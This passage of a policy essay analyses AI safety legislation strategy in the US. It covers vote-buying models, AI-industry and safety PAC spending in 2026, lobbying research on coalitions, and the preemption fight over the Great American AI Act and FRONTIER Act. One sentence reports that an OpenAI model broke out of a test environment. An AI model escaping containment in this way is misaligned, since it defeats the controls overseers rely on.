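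| Bill | Yes votes | Cheapest members for the rival to detach | Cost to the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 3 | Cruz, who is indifferent | Almost nothing |
| 60 | 3 | Cruz, for 20 | 20 |
| 50 | 4 | Dunn for almost nothing, Cruz for 30 | 30 |
| 40 | 4 | Dunn for 10, one of the others for 40 | 50 |
| 25 | 4 | Any two, for 25 each | 50 |
| 20 | 5 | Evans for almost nothing, two others for 20 each | 40 |

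The strictest bill that can win three votes is the easiest to defeat, because Cruz barely prefers it to no law. Weakening it to 40 makes it much harder to defeat. Weakening it further doesn't help, because Adams, Baker and Cruz's support for the bill weakens as fast as Dunn's grows. At 20 the committee is unanimous, but the rival can spend less to break the coalition than at 40, because no member strongly prefers the bill to no law.

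A favour can strengthen one member's support without changing the bill for the others. If Adams keeps the bill at 50 and gets Dunn a road that he values at 15, the rival has to pay 45 instead of 30, and the audits stay in the law. Groseclose and Snyder's advice to strengthen the weakest members works well with such favours but badly with amendments that please one member and disappoint three.

### AI money in the 2026 elections

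US law forbids paying legislators for their votes, but a super PAC may raise and spend unlimited sums to help or hurt candidates, as long as it doesn't coordinate with them. The best-funded super PAC on the industry's side is Leading the Future, a network backed by venture capitalists and AI executives. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* noted in spring 2026 that the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed to have raised $140 million, a figure it has reason to advertise if it wants to worry legislators.

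Public First is a network of PACs on the safety side. Leicht's *The Flood* reports that it has ties to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Leicht also writes that Anthropic had only a few established organisations to choose from when it decided to fund political advocacy. He expects much more money to come from employees of AI companies, who will be able to sell their shares once the companies go public. That could give both sides far larger budgets by the 2028 elections.

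The two networks spent against each other in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. Public First backed Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the State Assembly, and Leading the Future opposed him. Leicht puts the spending on Bores's behalf at $19 million but doesn't break the figure down. Bores lost to Micah Lasher.

It is unclear whether the industry's money beat Bores, because Lasher had been the favourite from the start and the fight over AI spending raised Bores's profile. Leicht says nobody has "a very compelling story to tell about what happened". Public First's effect is also unclear, because Bores might have done worse without its help, but a very large sum wasn't enough to elect him.

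Counting each network's winners and losers in the November elections can't settle the question. When one party does well across the country, groups that backed its candidates in close races will look more powerful than groups that backed their opponents, whatever voters thought about AI. Groups can also improve their records by supporting candidates who were going to win anyway. A better test would compare similar candidates in similar districts, only some of whom faced attacks funded by AI money.

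### Punishment after the vote

In Groseclose and Snyder's model, the rival vote buyer pays legislators to vote no on a particular bill. Leading the Future's money reached the New York race after the legislature had passed the RAISE Act and the governor had signed it, so it couldn't change any votes on the bill. The money could still keep Bores out of Congress and show other legislators that they might face similar spending.

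Threatening members costs a buyer much less than buying their votes. A buyer with 60 to spend can't pay 30 to each of three members, but it can threaten to spend all 60 against any one of the nine who votes yes. If the threat works, the buyer spends nothing. If some members defy it, the buyer can spend the money against the one whose defeat would be the clearest warning to the others.

Suppose the rival will spend its 60 after the vote, either splitting it equally against everyone who voted yes or spending all of it against one of them, chosen at random.

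| Yes votes | Spent against each member if the rival attacks them all | Chance that a given member is the only target |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12 | 20% |
| 7 | 8.6 | 14% |
| 9 | 6.7 | 11% |

A larger majority lowers the average hostile spending each member can expect, whether the rival targets one member or divides its spending among all of them. The average is the same under either plan, but 60 spent against one person could end a career, while 6.7 spent against each of nine might go unnoticed, so the rival will usually prefer to concentrate its spending on one member.

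Members feel safer in a large coalition only while they expect the others to stay. Suppose each of the nine will accept a risk of up to 15%. The coalition is stable as long as it has at least seven members. But if three leave, the risk for the other six rises to about 17% and they leave too, so a bill that had four votes to spare loses all its support. The sponsor could guard against this by asking members to sign a joint pledge that takes effect only once at least seven have signed, so that nobody has to commit with only a few others.

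In a large legislature, the dilution is much less noticeable. Divided equally, $140 million would come to about $640,000 for each member of a bare House majority of 218, or $480,000 for each member of a veto-proof 290. At $19 million a race, the same money would cover about seven races. If the targets were chosen at random, a member's risk of being one of them would be 3.2% in the smaller majority and 2.4% in the larger one. Few members would change their vote over a difference of less than one percentage point, and a sponsor shouldn't give up much of a bill to get it.

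### Who becomes the example

Industry groups choose their targets deliberately. The RAISE Act passed with far more votes than it needed, and Leading the Future still spent heavily against Bores, one of its two sponsors. He would have been just as obvious a target if the majority had been 20 votes smaller or larger. He was also running for Congress, where he could have worked on a national law, so Leading the Future had a reason to oppose him that didn't apply to most other legislators who voted yes.

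If opponents target a bill's sponsors, extra votes do little to protect them. The votes mainly protect rank-and-file supporters, who were already fairly safe. Several prominent co-sponsors might protect a sponsor better than many quiet supporters, because opponents would have to divide their money or choose among them.

Opponents may instead pick the supporter who is easiest to beat. Cruz, who won the last election by nine hundred votes, is then in danger no matter how many colleagues from safe seats also vote yes. Another yes vote helps Cruz only if it comes from someone about as vulnerable. This conflicts with the earlier advice to insure against defections by recruiting members who don't share a weakness. Two vulnerable members make each other less likely to be singled out, but a credible threat could frighten both away before the vote.

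Leicht reports that industry spending has led candidates to stop commenting on AI, and that congressional leaders are encouraging members not to take a position. He doesn't name any of them, so it's hard to tell how common this is. It isn't universal, since some House members have joined the new caucus on AI safety. If he is right about even some legislators, the spending has an effect that doesn't appear in roll-call votes, because there are no votes on bills those members might otherwise have written.

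### When the other side spends too

Unlike the sponsor in Groseclose and Snyder's model, Public First can respond to its rival's attack, so it could promise to defend anyone whom Leading the Future attacks for voting yes. If Leading the Future can afford only one serious attack, a defence fund of 60 covers nine members as well as it covers five. That is much less than the 108 to 300 that the sponsor needed to make every member too expensive to buy. The fund also doesn't require weakening the bill.

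This works only if members believe the defence would help. A nervous legislator could point out that Bores had $19 million behind him in New York and still lost. An advocate could answer that Bores was an underdog for an open seat, while most legislators who vote on AI bills are incumbents with their own records and supporters.

An attack can also backfire. Transformer cites an NBC News poll in which respondents, on balance, viewed AI less favorably than ICE, the federal immigration enforcement agency. A candidate attacked by a network funded by AI executives can make that funding the subject of the campaign, which becomes easier the more the network spends. A network that understands this may advertise on issues other than AI, or save its money for races where voters won't learn who is paying.

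Safety money has the same problem. Leicht argues that each network has a reason to oppose whoever the other endorses, and that an opponent can offset a large, conspicuous effort with much less money. If a member wants to vote yes quietly, an offer of help from Public First might attract the attack it was supposed to deter. A sponsor should find out whether such a member wants protection before promising it.

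## Whether more allied organisations bring more votes

Coalition theory is about legislators' votes, but campaigns mostly recruit organisations, which can't vote on bills. An extra organisation helps a bill only if it changes a legislator's vote, stops a wavering supporter from defecting, or gets the bill onto an agenda. Political scientists have compared many lobbying campaigns to see how often allies make a difference.

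### The effect of numbers

*Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009), one of the most extensive studies of American lobbying, found that having more supporters helps very little. The researchers drew 98 federal issues at random from those lobbyists were working on between 1999 and 2002, and followed each for four years. They sorted the 2,221 main participants into 214 "sides", each made up of everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. Sides with more participants did slightly better, but the correlation was weak enough to be due to chance. Including groups from *Fortune* magazine's list of the 25 most powerful lobbies didn't help either. On the 64 issues where the researchers compared memberships, the side whose organisations had more members won 53% of the time.

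One reason is that larger campaigns tend to face larger opposition. Where both sides had organised groups, the resources of those seeking change and those resisting it had a correlation of about 0.4. For example, *Partners in Advocacy* (Mahoney and Baumgartner, 2015) reports that supporters of President Clinton's Patients' Bill of Rights spent $20 million on lobbying, while opponents spent $41 million.

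Geoff Lorenz looked at an earlier stage, the congressional committees where most bills die. He used the public positions that interest groups took on more than 4,700 bills between 2005 and 2014 to study which bills committees took up. He writes in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that large coalitions did worse than small ones, all else equal, and that campaign contributions made no detectable difference.

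Larger coalitions seem to help more with federal agencies. Dwidar (2021), in *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking*, studied comments that organisations co-signed on nearly 350 proposed rules and found that larger and richer coalitions had more influence. But officials who write a rule don't need to assemble a majority, so this finding may not apply to a legislature.

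*Informational Lobbying*, a review of the research, puts 60% confidence in the claim that outcomes depend on the balance of groups, or of spending, for and against a proposal. This supports the idea that more allies help slightly more than Baumgartner and colleagues' results do, but it hardly justifies giving up part of a bill to gain another organisation's support.

### The effect of variety

There is better evidence that having varied supporters helps a bill. In Lorenz's data, committees favoured bills whose supporters came from many different industries and causes, and he calls the difference substantial. He gives the example of the 2017 tax cuts, which passed even though more organisations opposed the bill than supported it. The supporters represented a wider range of interests than the opponents.

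Lorenz attributes this to scarce committee time, which leads chairs to prefer bills that can get through the later stages. Support from many kinds of organisation suggests that a bill can do so. He cites Robin Phinney, who argues in a book on lobbying coalitions that a message is more persuasive when different kinds of groups deliver it together. Lorenz adds that a varied coalition has ties to more kinds of district and so gets access to more legislators.

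He also found that variety mattered more under divided government, which the United States will have from January 2027. His sample included the Congress of 2007 to 2009, when Democrats also had majorities in both chambers under a Republican president.

Diversity can also hurt a coalition's chances. *When Diversity Works* (Junk 2019) examined 122 coalitions on 50 issues in Denmark, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom. More diverse coalitions were more likely to get what they wanted on issues that drew a lot of lobbying, but less likely on issues that drew little. Dissimilar partners are hard to coordinate and can damage one another's reputations, and policymakers worry less about broad support when few people are paying attention. A federal AI safety bill attracts plenty of lobbyists, so diversity should help. A technical amendment on auditors' qualifications might do better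 with two or three specialist groups behind it.

The kind of variety in a coalition also matters. Dwidar found that agencies favoured coalitions with different types of organisation, but did not favour bipartisan ones. Legislatures may differ, since a Senate bill in 2027 will need at least four Republican votes to end debate. Heaney and Leifeld suggest in *Contributions by Interest Groups to Lobbying Coalitions* that members may also work harder for a bipartisan coalition if they take support from both parties as a sign that it will win.

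David Nelson and Susan Webb Yackee found in 2012 that coalitions influenced agency rules when their members agreed and some could supply technical information. In *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, Dwidar studied groups that speak for people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. Working in a coalition didn't by itself make this advocacy influential, but having varied and well-funded partners did.

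### Selection bias

None of these researchers could assign allies to bills at random, so the results partly reflect which campaigns recruit allies and which organisations agree to join. Suppose an easy bill passes 50% of the time with five allies and 60% with 20, while a hard bill passes 20% of the time with five and 30% with 20. If campaigns recruit five allies for easy bills and 20 for hard ones, small alliances will win 50% of the time and large ones 30%, so the extra allies will appear to do harm even though they raise every bill's chance of passing by 10 points.

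It is just as easy to overestimate how much allied organisations help. Like PACs that back likely winners, organisations that join campaigns already ahead will have good records even if they contribute nothing.

Partners with different aims may also have to settle for less. For example, safety groups might want audits, incident reports and a power to suspend dangerous models, while a business association will join only if they drop the suspension power. Dropping it makes the broader coalition more likely to achieve all its stated goals, because those goals are now more modest. A study that compares outcomes with stated goals would count this as a success for variety, but an advocate who wanted the suspension power might not see it as one.

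| Study | More groups | More kinds of group | How selection could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baumgartner and colleagues | Weakly positive, possibly chance | Most sides were already varied | Large sides form where opposition is strong, which hides any benefit of size |
| Lorenz, on LegBranch | Negative | Positive | A bill with wide appeal may attract both varied supporters and the committee's attention |
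| Junk | Not the study's question | Positive on busy issues, negative on quiet ones | Varied coalitions may ask for less, and partners who couldn't agree never formed one |
| Dwidar | Positive | Positive for types of organisation, but not for bipartisanship | Groups choose which rules to comment on together |

The same doubt applies to the result that most favours large alliances, which concerns allies inside government. Using the data on the 98 issues, Mahoney and Baumgartner found that a single organisation's resources had almost no bearing on how many officials took up its cause. But a side whose combined resources were one standard deviation higher had about 46% more government allies. These allies appear to matter a great deal, since the published book reports that the side with more senior officials won 78% of the time. The 2008 manuscript put that share at 45%, so the 78% figure deserves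 some caution.

If outside groups recruit officials and officials win fights, recruiting more groups should help a side indirectly. But the researchers didn't record whether the groups or the officials joined first. Mahoney and Baumgartner believe from their interviews that the groups usually did, though they accept that some lobbyists may have followed the officials. In a review of the book, Yackee (2010) asked whether government allies are better seen as a goal of lobbying than as a resource lobbyists start with. If so, a side with many government allies has already achieved much of what it needs to win.

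### The case for a popular movement

Among AI risk advocates, the argument about allies is mostly about whether to build a broad popular movement. Alex McCoy, who heads left-wing coalition work at the advocacy group Humans First, and John Sherman, president of the AI Risk Network, both want one. Their reasoning, as they explained it to Transformer in 2026, goes roughly like this:

1. The AI industry has more money and political influence than safety advocates can overcome by persuasion.
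2. Organised constituencies, such as workers and voters, have power that could match the industry's.
3. These people will mobilise over jobs, surveillance, children and data centres, but few will turn out over human extinction.
4. Congress will legislate on AI in any case, and whichever constituencies show up will shape the law.
5. Safety advocates should therefore join forces with people who have these other worries, or the law will leave out catastrophic risk.

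There is decent evidence for the third step. A March 2026 protest in San Francisco against the race to build more powerful AI drew a couple of hundred people at most, and in a 2025 poll every demographic group ranked existential risk last among its worries about AI. Sherman's main concern is existential risk, but he thinks advocates have to take "side roads" to get there. He wants ordinary people to raise the subject in their own communities.

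The second step, from more members to more votes, is harder to establish. Workers and voters clearly have power, but the side with more members won barely more than half of the fights that Baumgartner and colleagues studied. Members may need to live in the right districts, or to care enough about the bill to base their own votes on it.

The conclusion also overstates the danger of being left out. California's SB 53, which deals mainly with catastrophic risk, became law without a mass movement behind it. McCoy could fairly answer that Wiener had to give up the audits and most of the fines, and that a stronger constituency might have saved them.

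### The case against one

Leicht, in *Don’t Build An AI Safety Movement*, made the opposite case in September 2025. His argument has these steps:

1. The policies that would reduce the risk keep changing as the technology changes.
2. A popular movement holds together around fixed demands, and its members often see a change of demands as betrayal.
3. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, so leaders can't point to results to justify a change.
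4. The movement will therefore get stuck on outdated demands, or more popular causes will take it over.
5. Opponents will hold its excesses against safety experts, and will dismiss genuine public concern as the work of donors.
6. Safety organisations and their funders should therefore stay out of movement-building.

Leicht contrasts AI with road safety, where campaigners could move from seat belts to car design to speed limits because everyone could see whether deaths were falling. He thinks a movement built around a pause at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, would now be demanding something unworkable.

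The point about changing demands is stronger for technical thresholds than for institutions. Advocates have asked for outside audits and incident reports since at least SB 1047 in 2024, and both are still in the FRONTIER Act. A movement could campaign for independent testing and leave the choice of tests to experts. Leicht answers that vague demands are easy to satisfy with laws that do little for safety.

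Sherman's own career provides some evidence for the point about credibility. The Center for AI Safety hired him to run its public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. He said he regretted the wording.

A more serious case followed in April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Police arrested a man who had reportedly posted in the online forum of PauseAI, an activist group, and PauseAI condemned the attack. Leicht's argument implies that such an event will hurt every safety organisation. Transformer drew the opposite lesson, that angry people are more dangerous when no movement gives them a peaceful outlet, but one attack is too little evidence to show which view is right.

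### How each side replies

McCoy calls Leicht's position a kind of "anti-politics", since Congress won't wait for safety experts to feel comfortable with the public. Sherman replies that the quiet approach has left the field stuck. In Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, Cathy Rogers of the research group Social Change Lab says many experts underestimate what the public can understand. She points out that climate groups disagree about a lot but share the goal of limiting warming. She isn't sure people worried about AI could agree on a shared goal.

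PauseAI's American branch welcomes people with any worry about AI as long as they support its proposed solutions, according to its organising director, Felix de Simone. That should keep other causes from taking over, but it makes those proposals even harder to revise, because agreement on them holds the members together.

Leicht replied to McCoy that existential risk could be left out of the resulting law anyway, because the causes that draw crowds, such as a moratorium on data centres, would displace it. Transformer answered that existential risk is already at the bottom of the public's priorities and may need other causes to get onto the agenda. But the legislature's priorities differ from the public's, as SB 53 shows. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI safety, shares Leicht's worry. He expects that passionate allies who understand the problem poorly would overwhelm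 safety advocates, and gives the argument over data centres' water use as an example.

Rogers and Leicht also disagree about radicals. Rogers cites Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads. The protests were unpopular but drew attention to home insulation, and more moderate groups then won changes in policy. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates if people see the two as separate, but doubts that people would here, because the same donors might fund both.

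Leicht recommends separate organisations that each speak for one constituency, such as workers or artists, on the issues it cares about. His model is Encode, a youth group that has worked on legislation against child sexual abuse material. McCoy would recruit many of the same people, but he and Leicht differ over whether these constituencies should form one movement or cooperate from bill to bill.

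The lobbying studies can't settle that, because both plans would bring in varied partners and none of the studies tested a mass movement. Leicht's version has a practical advantage for a single bill, because a union can campaign for the clause its members want without approving every change to a computing threshold. McCoy's version might frighten legislators more at an election, if the movement lasts that long.

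### Testing whether partners overlap

Under either plan, a sponsor has to decide which organisations to approach. Mahoney and Baumgartner describe a practical method that campaigners used in 2000 on both sides of a bill on permanent normal trade relations with China. Strategists for the business coalition read out the names of Republicans they needed to reach, and companies volunteered for the ones they could talk to. A congressional leader on the other side compared his own sessions to handing out "homework assignments". His partners took on legislators who were from their area, whom they knew personally, or with whom they agreed on other issues.

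A sponsor can test whether a possible partner would add votes by asking which undecided legislators it can influence, what connection it has with them, and who is already talking to them. An organisation that can name only legislators who already support the bill won't add votes, however large it is.

Suppose Dunn, on the invented committee, now has a 20% chance of joining Adams and Baker in voting yes, and Cruz still has a 30% chance. The bill needs only one of their two votes, so if they decide independently it has a 44% chance of passing. The last column of the table assumes that the nurses' union has already joined and raised Cruz's chance to 70%.

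| Possible partner | Whom it influences | Bill's chance with this partner alone | Bill's chance if the union has already joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nobody | 44% | 76% |
| Doctors' association | Cruz: from 30% to 60% alone, or from 70% to 72% after the union | 68% | 78% |
| Sheriffs' association | Dunn: from 20% to 40% | 58% | 82% |
| Safety group based in Adams's district | Adams, who is already certain | 44% | 76% |
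| Protest group that Dunn dislikes | Dunn: from 20% to 10% | 37% | 73% |

If the sponsor had no partners, the doctors would be a better recruit than the sheriffs. Once the union has joined, the doctors add less than two points because they reach Cruz through many of the same hospitals and voters as the union, while the sheriffs add six because they reach Dunn. The protest group makes the bill less likely to pass in both cases, even if it has more members than all the others combined.

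Overlap between partners is useful if one of them might leave. If the union has more than about a 31% chance of dropping out, the doctors become the better recruit again, because they could take over the union's work with Cruz.

The list should also include the leaders who decide whether a bill comes to a vote. In Utah, an ally with influence over Senate leaders might have helped Fiefia more than several allies who could each win over an ordinary senator.

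A sponsor can check some of a partner's claims before conceding anything. The union can say how many members it has in Cruz's district, and Cruz's staff may be willing to say whom they have heard from. It is harder to find out whether a meeting changed Cruz's mind. The sponsor can ask for Cruz's position before and after the union's campaign, but other events in between might also explain a change.

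## The broad alliance against preemption and the offer of a deal

An alliance formed for one fight often lasts into the next, when someone may offer a deal that suits only some of its members. Safety groups, unions, child-safety groups, populists and state officials all opposed the moratorium on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove in July 2025. Eleven months later, two members of the House offered federal safety requirements in return for a shorter and narrower moratorium, and many of the same groups rejected the offer.

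### The June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the 2025 moratorium. Bullock writes that Obernolte then spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a bill to displace state AI laws, until Lori Trahan agreed. He needed Democrats because Republicans had a House majority but were seven votes short of ending debate in the Senate. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, also argued that displacing state laws would take a bipartisan compromise. Trahan wrote that she decided to support a bill because of Mythos, an Anthropic model with unprecedented cyber capabilities.

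They released the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft, on 4 June 2026. Two more Democrats, Scott Peters and Suhas Subramanyam, and two more Republicans, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin, joined them. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) quotes the bill's two authors as saying that AI policy will last only "if it’s written by both parties".

The draft required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety plans, report serious incidents and let licensed outside organisations review their safeguards. It also gave $100 million a year to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that tests AI models, and let the center write detailed rules for the reviewers.

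Bullock thinks those rules would have achieved more than the state laws they replaced. Illinois, for example, has passed a law requiring audits, but developers will pay their own auditors and the law gives little detail on how to conduct the audits. He expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. A federal office could license auditors, police their conflicts of interest and revoke the licences of lax ones. It could also set a minimum quality for safety plans. Elon Musk's xAI complies with California's SB 53 with a plan that Bullock describes as bare-bones.

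In return, the draft would have suspended state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still have regulated how people use AI and enforced general laws, such as those on privacy and civil rights. Trahan's office said the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", with state attorneys general helping to enforce the federal version.

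It is uncertain how many other state laws the draft would have displaced. Bullock expects courts to look at what a law does in practice, because they have read similar clauses that way. The Supreme Court, for example, struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it in effect regulated slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could do. By the same reasoning, a state law on what chatbots may say to children could count as a law on development if companies can comply only by training their models differently. Bullock thinks the draft might have preempted Idaho's chatbot law for this reason, and almost certainly would have preempted a Texas ban on developing AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material.

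### Who opposed it

Hendrix (2026) reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* that two technology trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. The AFL-CIO, the country's largest union federation, criticised its preemption clause, as did the consumer groups Public Citizen and Public Knowledge.

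The draft bill also failed to win over Trahan's own party. On the day of its release, a group of House Democrats wrote in the House Commission on AI and the Innovation Economy's *House AI Commission on AI Discussion Draft* (2026) that the text "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", and that many of the organisations they had consulted agreed. This was a serious setback because the votes the bill still lacked were Democratic.

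Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the safety group with ties to the Public First PACs, began campaigning against preemption before the draft was public. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that earlier that week ARI launched advertisements in Massachusetts, Trahan's state, urging her "to oppose a ban on state AI legislation". ARI's president, Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, called preemption a "generational mistake". He said it would replace today's floor for state AI laws with "a federal ceiling", and that state lawmakers had been "a backstop for tech accountability" while Congress stalled.

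Leicht says the advertisements did not mention the draft's safety duties. By his account, they linked preemption to civil rights violations, murders and school shootings, and one ended with a candlelight vigil for dead children. He liked the draft, so he is not neutral, but voters who rank extinction last among their worries about AI were always more likely to respond to a message about children.

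Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, another safety group, was more favourable, praising the draft's attention to catastrophic risk and loss of control. But he thought a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", and that state laws on child safety and consumer protection did far more than the draft would.

On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption clause. The group included 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). They warned that a freeze would keep them from acting while AI was advancing quickly. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts state senator, joined other legislators in warning Trahan that a federal framework could severely weaken her own state's consumer protections.

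### Leicht's complaint about the alliance

Leicht argues that the safety groups had tied themselves to partners who could never accept this kind of deal. His argument runs as follows:

1. To defeat the moratorium, safety groups joined an alliance that ranged from the Democratic left to the populist right.
2. Its members agree that states should be free to regulate AI, and on little else.
3. Most of them, including unions, child-safety groups and populists, would never accept preemption in exchange for narrow rules on catastrophic risk.
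4. The alliance is therefore good at stopping federal bills and bad at accepting one, even when the bill would make AI safer.

Suppose, for example, that four partners each score a bill by taking the value to them of its federal duties and subtracting that of the state laws they would lose.

| Partner | Worth of the federal duties | Score with a broad freeze on state laws | Score with preemption limited to catastrophic risk | Score with a floor |
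|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety group | 6 | +2 | +3 | +6 |
| Child-safety group | 1 | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| Union | 1 | −4 | +1 | +1 |
| State legislators | 1 | −7 | −3 | +1 |

All four groups would oppose a freeze that gave them nothing in return. If the freeze came with federal duties, the safety group would gain and the others would still lose. If the safety group had promised to act only with its partners, it would have to reject a bill it would have accepted alone.

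Suppose that if the safety group broke with its partners, they would stay out of the next fight over a bare moratorium, and that their absence would raise the chance of losing that fight from 20% to 40%. A moratorium would leave the safety group worse off by 4, so the break would reduce its expected payoff by 0.8. The broad deal is worth 2 to it, so the group's support would have to raise the deal's chance of passing by more than 40 percentage points to make the break worthwhile. Such a large effect is hard to believe, since Leicht himself thinks the June draft would in all likelihood have failed anyway.

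Leicht worries more about the way it failed. A politician who cares about catastrophic risk but disagrees with unions or child-safety groups has seen what happened to Trahan, and may decide not to try. He proposes funding several independent safety organisations, so that one can back a deal that another has to oppose.

It is harder to show that the partners caused the refusal. Steinhauser's objection supports Leicht, because the head of a safety group was rejecting a catastrophic-risk bill partly over child safety and consumer protection. The timing of ARI's advertisements also suggests that it would have fought preemption whatever Trahan had obtained in exchange, although ARI may have hoped to change the text before she published it. But Bullock, who works on catastrophic risk, also concluded that Congress should not pass the draft as written, and his main reason was safety. ARI could therefore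 have reached the same conclusion without any union or child-safety partners.

### The case for refusing

Bullock's main reason was that the June draft would have blocked future state laws. California, New York and Illinois meant their first frontier AI laws as a foundation, and he expects states to pass stronger ones in 2027, 2028 and 2029 as the risks become harder to deny. States have also found it much easier than Congress to pass AI laws, so a federal framework that was adequate for 2026 might have stayed in place long after it stopped being so.

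According to Leicht, ARI and its allies also believed that waiting would get them a better deal. They expected more state laws to give developers a stronger reason to want a federal law, and growing public concern to improve what Congress offered. The second expectation had some support. Hendrix cites a survey from earlier in 2026 in which 65% of Americans, including 53% of Republicans, said that the government had done too little to regulate AI.

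Another argument, which Leicht thinks is worth taking seriously, is electoral. If Democrats are going to write the country's AI laws, and no Democrat can build a majority against unions, child-safety groups and public opinion, then a deal that those groups reject cannot succeed. On this view, the partners limit what safety groups can accept because they limit what Congress can pass, and they would still limit Congress if safety groups left the alliance.

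Bullock argues to those who rejected the draft outright that waiting also does harm, because the executive branch improvises when there is no law. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. The company had no hearing, and the officials were using powers Congress had written for other purposes. Bullock wanted the critics to help fix the draft or propose a serious alternative. He predicted that if the draft preempted only laws on the same subjects as the new federal duties, most safety advocates and many child-safety advocates would support the bill or stay neutral.

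### The July bill

Seven weeks after the draft came out, its authors tried something close to that by splitting it up. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the draft would have gone to as many as eight House committees as a single bill. They put the duties on developers into the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which they introduced on 23 July with the same four co-sponsors and which went to two committees.

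The new bill covered only state rules on three subjects: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits of how developers manage it, and incident reports. The text in the U.S. House of Representatives version shows whom the authors hoped to satisfy:

- States could go on passing any law specifically meant to protect minors from AI, even one that put duties on developers.
- States could regulate the businesses that use AI, including through civil rights and consumer protection law, provided that they put no duties on developers over how they build, test or release models.
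- State attorneys general could choose to receive developers' safety reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules.

The first two clauses gave child-safety groups and unions much of what they had feared losing. The third gave attorneys general a new role. State legislators got the least, since they would still lose the power to write their own frontier safety laws. The July bill also dropped the June draft's time limit on preemption.

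It's not entirely clear whether the bill would block existing state laws. It bars states from adopting or enforcing any law that imposes "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three areas, but it doesn't define "new". A court could decide that New York's RAISE Act stands because it came first, or that the bill blocks any part of the act that goes beyond the federal rules.

The largest gain for safety groups was the power to suspend a model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. Bullock does not list this power among the June draft's provisions. He had also found that a developer could ignore a bad audit, which the bill partly fixed. A reviewer who finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. For lesser problems, the developer would have to explain in writing how it will respond, but the bill sets no penalty for rejecting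 the reviewer's advice.

Developers gained some protection from decisions like the one about Fable 5. They could ask for a hearing within ten days of an emergency order, and no federal official, including the president, could use other powers to restrict a model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. The president might not want to sign that limit into law.

In Representative Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), Peters credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with the improvements. Subramanyam called the bill "not perfect" but wanted one "that can actually pass this Congress". Sam Liccardo, a Silicon Valley Democrat who was not a sponsor, also urged the House to pass Obernolte's legislation.

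The July bill was a fairer test of Leicht's claim than the June draft, because the partners would have had to concede much less. If unions and child-safety groups had fought it as hard, he would have been right that they accept no preemption at all. But the House never forced anyone to take a position on it. By mid-September the House had not held a hearing on the bill, and Obernolte was hoping for one in November and a floor vote in December on a package that included it.

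### What the election changed

In June, Axios predicted that if Democrats won the House, the party's own framework would probably replace Trahan's bipartisan deal as the basis for a federal law. Democrats won both chambers, and more than half of the voters in an NBC exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice, according to Lau and colleagues. On 19 November, Trahan outlined a new version of the FRONTIER Act that would displace only state laws weaker than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting, and require disclosure and audits when a developer uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement.

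| | June draft | July bill | November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| State laws displaced | Those specifically regulating the development of AI models, for three years | New duties on developers over catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, with no end date | Only those weaker than the federal law |
| Main additions on safety | Safety plans, incident reports and outside reviews | Power to suspend a model | Wider incident reports; disclosure and audits for AI that builds AI |
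| Authors | Trahan and Obernolte | Trahan and Obernolte | Trahan; Obernolte had not signed on |
| Support it could attract | Republicans and companies that want one rulebook, with enough Democrats to reach 60 senators | The same, plus child-safety groups, unions and state attorneys general | Democrats and the groups that opposed the first two versions |

The terms offered to safety groups improved over time, as ARI had expected. In less than six months, they went from a broad freeze on state law to no freeze on stricter laws, and the federal duties grew. In the invented example, the safety group's score rises from 2 to 6, and for the first time no partner loses.

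Some of that was luck. In July Trahan was still praising "a single, clear national standard", and she moved to a floor only after an election that gave her party 56 senators and a large House majority. If Republicans had kept Congress, the next offer might have been worse than the one in June. The alliance's campaign may have taught Trahan that Democrats would not accept a ceiling, but events that summer also added pressure against one. The week she introduced the July bill, OpenAI disclosed that one of its models had broken out of a test environment, and Houchin, a Republican, cited the incident as a reason for the bill.

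The November version is also still an outline, and the groups that waited for it have no federal law. They probably lost little by refusing the June draft, because it had weak support in both parties and the White House, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), was sceptical of strict requirements on companies. But the floor doesn't show whether this alliance can accept a trade, because none of the partners has to give anything up for it. The burden falls on developers and on Republicans who want one national rulebook, and Trahan needs support from some of those Republicans.

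### What Obernolte is worth

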